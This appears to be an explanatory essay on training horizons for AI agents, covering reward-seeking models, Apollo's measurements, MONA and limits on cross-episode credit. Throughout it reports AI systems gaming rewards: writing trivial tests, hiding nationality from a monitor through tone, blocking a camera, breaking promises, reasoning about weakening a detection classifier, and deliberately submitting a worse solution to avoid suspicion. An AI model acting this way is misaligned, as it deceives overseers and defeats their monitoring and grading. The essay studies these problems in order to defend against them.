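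A model that always acts as though it were in training must guess from past training when its reward will arrive. If every grade came within an hour, it has little reason to plan for next month. If developers sometimes revised rewards up to 90 days later, it might treat anything in the next 90 days as relevant to its reward. So a longer horizon in training could make the model plan further ahead in deployment, even though it remained an on-episode seeker. This is an inference from how such a model would reason, and it depends on whether the model has learned when its grades became final, which the training updates alone don't guarantee.

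Persistent memory can change a model's belief about how long its episodes last, even after training has ended. If an agent's notes record that on Thursday developers lowered the grade for Monday's work, a later copy that reads them has evidence that grades stay open for several days, even if its own training never taught it this. Online training, which updates a model on its work for real users, gives the model real rewards to plan for. It may teach the model that its episodes are short if each reward covers a single short task, but if rewards depend on how a project turns out months later, the model would be right to think its episodes are long.

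Memory can spread goals as well as beliefs. Redwood Research worries that one copy of a model might adopt an ambitious long-term goal, by chance or because someone gave it an ambitious task, and then pass the goal on through notes, shared context or online training. It cites a period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X as an early example of a stray trait spreading this way. Long-term goals are more likely to spread, because a copy that pursues only its current reward has little reason to recruit others.

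Whether one such copy matters depends on how many others it affects. If each affected copy passes the goal to an average of 0.5 others, one copy leads to about two affected copies in total, including itself. If the average is above 1, the number can keep growing. Tests at release would provide little evidence about this spread, since the goal might not appear until months later.

### Rewards from a distant future

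Alex Mallen, who wrote both Redwood Research essays, considered a more extreme possibility in *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (February 2026). As Redwood Research restated the argument in May, whoever ends up in power will probably reward AIs that helped them, because doing so would take very few resources. They could check records of a model's past actions and reward the helpful ones. They could also simulate the model in its earlier situation and reward it there, so a model deciding what to do now could not be sure it wasn't in such a simulation. If a model expected someone other than its developers to control these rewards, it might act against the developers without ever having had contact with that party.

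A simple inequality shows when this would change a model's decision. Let c be the share of its current reward that the model would give up by helping. Let p be the amount by which helping raises its chance of a later payment as large as a full reward, and let v be the weight it gives to a reward that distant, from 0 to 1. The model gains by helping if

p · v > c

If p is 0.001 and v is 1, the model would give up at most a tenth of a percent of its current reward. But some choices don't affect current reward. For example, a monitor might expect the same reward whether or not it reports an ambiguous log entry, and then even a very small p could determine whether it does. Developers can make promises too, so the direction of the effect depends on who the model expects to be in control later.

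*Secret loyalties likely raise remote influenceability* (2026) says that to respond to such an incentive, a model would have to understand the outside world very well, work out who might control its reward and what they want, and weigh later reward against immediate reward. It would also have to care about reward beyond the current episode. The essay notes that training tends to remove the response if it reduces immediate reward, but does nothing to remove it otherwise.

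The requirement to care beyond the episode is slightly too strict. Suppose a future government found the transcript of a model's action, gave it a high score and trained the model on it. That score would reinforce the original action, so an on-episode seeker could want it too, as long as it set no limit on how much later the score could arrive. Redwood Research raises this possibility in a note and suggests that fitness-seekers without such a limit might in practice behave like models scheming for long-term power.

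If a model's rewards have always arrived within minutes, it may never learn to value a payment years away. Developers who often revise rewards months later, however, repeatedly expose the model to scores that change long after the action. Redwood Research warns that rewards based on long-term measurements might make an AI more responsive to long-term manipulation by outsiders.

Mallen's argument identifies a real incentive for a certain kind of model, but gives little evidence of how likely such a model is. The actors who might reward the model are unknown and may want opposite things, and the model would have to trust a promise that nobody has made to it. Redwood Research itself calls manipulation without any communication plausible but quite uncertain.

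### A weakened classifier

There is some evidence of a model acting as a beyond-episode seeker would. Researchers deliberately produced a model that exploits its rewards, using environments from the training of commercial models. They then asked it to write a prompt for a classifier that would detect such exploits and other worrying reasoning. The model reasoned about how to weaken the classifier without making this obvious.

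Nobody was going to apply the classifier to that episode, so weakening it could not have helped the model avoid detection there. It might have helped in later episodes, which fits the idea that the model cared about reward for other copies. A simpler explanation is that training a model to exploit rewards can make it misbehave more generally, so it might have sabotaged the classifier without considering future reward. The researchers who made the March estimates consider the case weak evidence, partly because the model was built to exploit its rewards. The case also involves no comparison between models trained with shorter and longer horizons.

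### Apollo's measurements of reward-seeking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested on a larger scale whether models follow their graders. The researchers, from the evaluation organization Apollo Research and OpenAI, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what a grader rewards. A model that aims to satisfy the grader and one that aims to do what its developers intend behave identically when the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs so that what the grader rewards appeared to differ from what the developers intend.

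To change a belief, they trained a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one version, the documents said that OpenAI's automatic grader preferred one style of code and that OpenAI's leaders preferred the opposite style. In a second version, they swapped the two preferences. The researchers then gave both versions of the model the same programming tasks. Let R₁ be how often the model uses a style when the grader is said to prefer it, and R₂ how often it uses that style when the leaders are said to prefer it. The measure is

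Δ = log(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − log(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive Δ means the model favors the grader's preference over the other party's. Giving the other party the opposite preference matters because a model that learns only the grader's preference may infer that users share it. In early experiments without this contrast, the method failed to identify which party's preference a model was following.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained, one each to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leaders. It identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exceptions came from the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers think this model had learned its assigned preference less well than the other two.

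They then studied four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model with no safety training. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 versions with different beliefs and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. Comparisons that left out the grader, such as users against leaders, changed much less. The increase was clear on short Python problems but mixed on some longer agentic tasks.

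Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards completing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion raised the odds of a broken promise about 2-fold at the early checkpoint and about 68-fold at the late one. The 87 percent is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it was given any invented documents, so the documents about honesty account for most of its change in behaviour. The late checkpoint could behave honestly, but its honesty depended heavily on its beliefs about what the grader rewarded. A second test, in which a model could falsify reports to regulators,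 gave a similar pattern.

Training a model to exploit its rewards had a similar effect. An outside group had trained two models on coding tasks, where they learned to alter the tests. On short Python problems, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, although the trend over time comes from a single training run. Training on invented documents may also change a model in unintended ways, and models recalled the documents less reliably in complex tasks. These problems are less likely to explain the increase at later checkpoints, because every checkpoint was trained on the same documents.

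The measure does not show which rewards a model seeks. An on-episode seeker would follow the grader to earn its current reward, a goal-guarding beyond-episode seeker would do so to protect its goal, and both would score high. A model's statements about its motives can be just as ambiguous. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model may have feared a lower grade for that task, or what developers would do to later copies.

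The experiments also did not vary the horizon of training. The early and late o3 checkpoints differed in how much reinforcement learning they had received, and most of the test tasks were short. To isolate the effect of the horizon, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on the same tasks for the same length of time, grading one on events up to an hour later and the other on events up to a week later. They would then need a test in which a model that cared about other episodes would behave differently from one that cared only about the current episode.

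## How can developers measure and limit the horizon?

Developers can work out much of a system's horizon before training. They need to know what survives the end of an episode, the last event that can change each reward, which actions receive that reward, and how they will choose between checkpoints. Suppose a company trains a coding agent on its live codebase and lets it keep a file of notes. Tests score each patch immediately, and a reviewer adds to the score on day 7 if the patch still works.

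| What to check | Answer for this agent | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| What survives an attempt | The notes, the codebase and a package cache | An attempt can affect later ones |
| The last event that can change a reward | The reviewer's check on day 7 | The horizon is up to 7 days |
| Which actions receive the reward | The commands of the attempt that wrote the patch | A note earns nothing when a later attempt passes its own tests |
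| How developers choose checkpoints | Each runs on its own copy of the codebase for a month, and the one with fewer bug reports wins | Selection can favour effects up to a month away |

Developers have to consider the answers together. The third row alone misses an incentive to write notes for later attempts, which arises only when the agent has both memory and a late grade. In a note, Monday's agent could ask Tuesday's to repair a weakness in Monday's patch. The patch would then be more likely to work on day 7, and Monday's commands, including the note, would get the credit.

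### Drawing the paths

A causal influence diagram makes such combinations easier to find. It has one node for the agent's decision, one for each thing the decision may affect, and a utility node for each reward that training credits to the decision. Arrows run from causes to effects. Here are two of the paths that start from Monday's note:

Monday's note → Tuesday's agent repairs Monday's patch → the patch works on day 7 → Monday's reward

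Monday's note → Tuesday's agent finishes its own task sooner → Tuesday's reward

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) restates a rule that Tom Everitt and colleagues published in 2021. In a diagram with a single decision, an incentive to control a variable is possible exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to a utility node. For the note, Monday's reward is a utility node but Tuesday's isn't, because training credits Tuesday's reward only to Tuesday's commands. The agent may therefore have an incentive to get Monday's patch repaired, but none to speed up Tuesday's own task. If the developers passed credit back between attempts, Tuesday's reward would become a utility node too, and both paths would carry an incentive.

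The diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, or whether it favours help or harm. For example, when developers score attempts against the group's average, a path runs from each attempt through the other attempts' scores to its own credit, and an attempt can gain credit by sabotaging the others. The rule also assumes a learner that optimizes its utility nodes correctly. The short-sighted Q-learner in the cooperation game had no path from its action to any later reward that counted, yet it sometimes cooperated for long periods, so developers also need to test what training actually does.

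### A paired test

The cooperation game is a good basis for such a test because it includes a sacrifice that benefits the player only in the next episode. In a version for language models, two copies of a model could train on the same tasks in the same order. Each copy can spend part of an attempt writing a note, which lowers its chance of success on that attempt by 5 percentage points. The "linked" copy receives its own notes in the next attempt, where a good note raises its chance of success by 30 points. The "cut" copy receives notes of similar quality written by another model, and the developers discard the notes it writes. Both copies get the same practice in reading notes, but only the linked copy can benefit from writing them.

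If credit stops at the end of each attempt, both copies should gradually give up writing notes. If instead the linked copy ends up writing notes in 40 percent of attempts and the cut copy in 5 percent, something in the system is rewarding the effect on later attempts, and the developers have to go back to the audit to find it. To estimate how far the horizon extends, they can repeat the test with notes that become readable only after five attempts, or after a week.

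Even if neither copy writes notes, an incentive to write them may still exist. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* distinguishes an incentive that training reveals to a learner from one the learner pursues. A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because of limited capacity, too little training or chance. Krueger and colleagues kept their tests extremely simple so they could be confident a learner would pursue any incentive training revealed.

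Nobody can be that confident with a language model, because it may never try the action during training. If a model writes a useful note in one attempt out of 10,000 and trains on 5,000 attempts, there is a 61 percent chance that it never writes one. Training can't reinforce an action that never occurs. In early versions of one of the MONA experiments, the starting model hardly ever tried to cheat, so ordinary training produced an honest model too.

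Developers can check for this by training a third copy whose notes receive full credit for the next attempt's reward. If even that copy doesn't learn to write notes, the test was too weak to detect the incentive. They can also start every copy from a version that already writes notes and see whether training removes the habit. They need several runs of each kind. The short-sighted Q-learner cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, so a test with five runs would have missed the cooperation about 13 percent of the time. Even a well-run test would not catch a goal-guarding model that waits until after release to help later copies.

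### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also proposed a way to remove the later benefit, called context swapping. N learners train in N copies of an environment and cycle through the copies in order, moving after each step, so learner i is in copy (i + t) mod N at step t. A learner that gives up reward to improve its environment therefore leaves the benefit to another learner. If N is larger than the number of steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to an earlier copy before selection.

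Suppose an agent that always cooperates competes with one that always defects in the cooperation game. Selection favours the cooperator when each agent stays in its own environment. If they swap environments after every step, the cooperator always follows a defection and earns −1, while the defector always follows a cooperation and earns 1/2, so selection favours the defector.

In both simple tests, swapping reduced the sacrifices to nearly the level of learners trained without population-based training, and no run with swapping had a Q-learner that cooperated most of the time. The main exception was a population of 10 learners with selection after every step, where Krueger and colleagues still saw up to 20 percent cooperation. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that the benefit of cooperating can still go to the same weights. Each learner follows the same neighbour from copy to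 copy, and selection replaces weak learners with duplicates of strong ones, so a duplicate may follow the cooperator it came from. A few such pairs make up a large share of a small population.

Swapping failed in the news-recommendation simulation. When the researchers combined it with population-based training, it had no significant effect on how fast or how far the audience changed, although 20 learners and an interval of ten steps met the condition on N. Without population-based training, it mainly hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment, because the 20 audiences become different from one another and the best recommendations for one may be wrong for another.

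Developers of a language model usually run many copies with the same weights. Whether swapping helps depends on how training assigns credit. If the return adds up the rewards that one running copy earns in successive attempts, moving that copy to another codebase after each attempt works, because its later rewards no longer depend on what it did earlier. If an attempt's grade depends on the later state of the codebase, as with the reviewer's check on day 7, moving the copy makes no difference. Swapping also fails if developers compare whole checkpoints and each checkpoint's copies rotate only among themselves, since the benefits stay with the same weights. In that case, the checkpoints would have to swap codebases with each other.

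### MONA: approval in place of later rewards

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It removes the credit for later outcomes and puts in its place an overseer's judgement of where an action is likely to lead. Ordinary training credits a step with its whole return, but MONA credits step i with only

rᵢ + aᵢ

where rᵢ is the step's own reward and aᵢ is the overseer's approval. A step is a whole stretch of work, such as writing a set of tests, and ends when a reward or a response from the environment arrives. After the agent has finished an episode, Farquhar and colleagues cut the transcript into steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and run an ordinary policy-gradient update on the pieces. The incentivized horizon is then a single step, though the agent can still learn to do things that pay off much later if the overseer sees their value.

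MONA is meant to prevent cheating that takes several steps, even when the overseer doesn't notice it. In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that was scored on those tests. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests. After about 500 training steps, when asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. With MONA, the test-writing step gets no credit for how well the code later scores, and the agent wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA agents earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

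A second experiment involved loan applications. The agent first summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Agents with ordinary training scored higher, although a monitor for mentions of nationality found almost none. These agents had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, their scores fell sharply. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and the change hardly affected their scores.

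The third experiment used a small grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole for 1 point each. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent is supposed to deliver only one. But it can block the camera with a box and then deliver two. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final rates from the data that the original researchers had released:

| Training | Blocked the camera and cheated | Did the task as intended |
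|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, with approval based on an ideal policy | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a policy that always cheated, and the training removed the cheating. So MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering how to cheat.

### What the overseer has to foresee

The results depend on approval that isn't based on observed outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers let a frozen model make the decision from each summary and used the resulting reward as the summary's approval. The agent quickly learned to hint at nationality in a way that influenced the frozen model. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval. At the safe end, overseers imagine finishing the task themselves and judge whether the action would help. At the other end, they let the episode play out in the real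 world and approve whatever led to reward, which is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

A forecast based on past outcomes can have the same weakness. A reward model trained on which patches survive would give entangled patches high scores, but an engineer judging how well they were made would probably give them lower ones.

If the overseer's foresight is perfect, MONA finds the best policy. If the approval correctly reflects how well an expert would do from each point onwards, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. But MONA misses strategies whose value no overseer can foresee. Suppose writing a note lowers the reward in the current attempt by 0.05 and raises it in the next by 0.30. An overseer who forecasts this correctly gives the note a net credit of +0.25. If the overseer sees no use for the note, its net credit is −0.05 and training discourages it. Farquhar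 and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and MONA probably wouldn't have taught it.

Rough foresight can be good enough for simpler tasks. In the grid, the researchers added a lot of random noise to the approval and still found a horizon at which the agent did the task without blocking the camera. They used a version of MONA that credits real rewards only over the next M steps. A larger M generally made the agent more capable and the cheating more common.

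Heath replaced the ideal approval with two simple classifiers trained on examples. One estimated the probability of intended behaviour, the other estimated the probability of cheating, and the approval was the first minus the second. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat, so the result doesn't yet show that learned approval is safe.

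MONA doesn't stop an agent from cheating within one step, for instance by writing code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers, and the agent still has an incentive to impress the overseer. MONA also doesn't guarantee what the model will want, though Redwood Research suggests that it might produce a model that cares only about the return on its current action, which would make a takeover harder. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025, which they considered too weak to justify the loss of performance. Agents have become much more capable since then, so that reason is now less persuasive.

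### Simpler limits

Developers can also shorten the horizon without an overseer's forecasts. Four simple limits work at different points, and each leaves some routes open.

| Limit | What it closes | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit across attempts | Direct reward for helping a later attempt, through memory or the environment | Late grades, scoring within a group, choice of checkpoints | The agent doesn't learn what is worth recording or trying out for later |
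| Clearing the memory | Notes to later attempts | The environment, late grades, effects on users | Lessons from earlier attempts |
| Grading from a snapshot | Later events in the live environment | Credit across attempts, effects on users, choice of checkpoints | Faults that appear only in use |
| A fixed cutoff for grades | Later results, revised rewards and late user feedback | Everything before the cutoff, and effects on future training data | Slow faults and misconduct that comes to light late |

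Developers can remove credit across attempts by setting the cross-episode discount to 0. LaMer scored 12 to 19 percentage points higher than ordinary training within three attempts. That gap is a rough upper estimate of the performance lost by removing the credit, since practice with the memory may explain part of it. Developers can recover some of the loss by having a judge score each note as soon as the agent writes it, which is in effect MONA applied to notes.

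Clearing the memory after every attempt stops notes from affecting later attempts. If developers clear it only after every tenth attempt, the first attempt in each group can still affect the next nine. Clearing the notes file is not enough when an agent shares a codebase with later copies, because it can leave them a message in a code comment. Clearing the memory can also greatly reduce performance when old lessons are useful, as they were for Mistral Large at the simulated bank. Developers could clear the memory in training and keep it after release, but then the model would not have practiced using it.

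A less drastic option is to have another model filter what the agent passes on, which could keep facts about the project and delete instructions to later copies. Agents might still evade the filter, as in the loan experiment, where they passed on a forbidden fact through the tone of a text that a monitor was reading. If training credits an agent with what later attempts achieve, it also rewards hints that get past the filter. Without that credit, the agent gains much less from evading the filter, so filtering works best combined with the first limit.

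Developers can take a snapshot of the codebase when the attempt ends and grade that copy, so later events in the live product don't affect the grade. To catch faults that appear only in use, they can run the copy for a week on recorded traffic. Later consequences inside the copy would then affect the grade, but the agent would gain nothing by influencing engineers, users or other agents, because none of them are in it. Entangled patches would also lose their advantage, since nobody tries to remove anything from the copy.

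A fixed cutoff makes every reward final after a set time, so unlike a discount, it completely removes the influence of later results. The right length depends on how quickly problems appear. If the delay before a fault shows up follows an exponential distribution with an average of ten days, a 7-day cutoff catches half of the faults and a 30-day cutoff catches 95 percent. With the 7-day cutoff, training will favour patches that fail on day 8 over patches that fail on day 6, even if the later failures do more damage. Developers who discover on day 30 that a model cheated can improve the grader for future tasks, but they can no longer lower the reward for the task it cheated on. They also have to apply the cutoff when they compare checkpoints, or later results will still influence which model they select.

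### The case for longer horizons

Reinforcement learning pioneers Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that developers should lengthen the horizon instead, by having agents learn from one continuous stream of experience that lasts for months or years. A health assistant could follow a user's sleep and exercise over many months, and a science agent could work towards a new material over a long series of experiments. Some steps towards these goals bring no immediate benefit or even do harm at first, so an agent that aims only at results within a short episode would never learn to take them.

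They also object to rewards that people assign before seeing the consequences. They think this usually limits an agent's performance, because the agent can't discover a strategy that its judges fail to appreciate. For example, they would rather ask people whether a cake tasted good than ask an expert to judge the recipe. To keep such agents under control, they suggest a reward function that selects measurements to suit the user's goal, such as heart rate and sleep for fitness, and adapts when the user is dissatisfied.

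Silver and Sutton accept that agents with long-term goals would give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that agents might become harder to interpret as they move away from human ways of thinking. But they expect safety benefits too. An agent could notice that it was causing distress and change its behaviour, and people could correct a bad reward function step by step. Real-world experiments also take time, which might slow AI systems that improve themselves.

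The hope for gradual correction is the weakest of these points, because it depends on people noticing what is going wrong. An agent rewarded for a user's satisfaction over several months could also increase its reward by discouraging complaints. The point about time is stronger, and waiting for late rewards slows training in the same way.

Farquhar and colleagues agree that approval limits what an agent can discover, so the disagreement is mainly about when that limit is worth accepting. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a surprising move that wins is a good move. If a health assistant has a surprising success, it might have made a real discovery, or it might have persuaded the user to wear the sensor only after a good night's sleep. The measurements could look the same in both cases.

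The argument for using real outcomes is also separate from the argument for long horizons, because some real outcomes arrive quickly. For example, people can taste a cake on the evening they bake it. A language exam may come months after the first lesson, but if an outside body sets and marks it, a tutoring agent has few ways to raise the score other than teaching well. A long horizon is therefore easier to justify for the tutoring agent than for a coding agent that writes its own tests.
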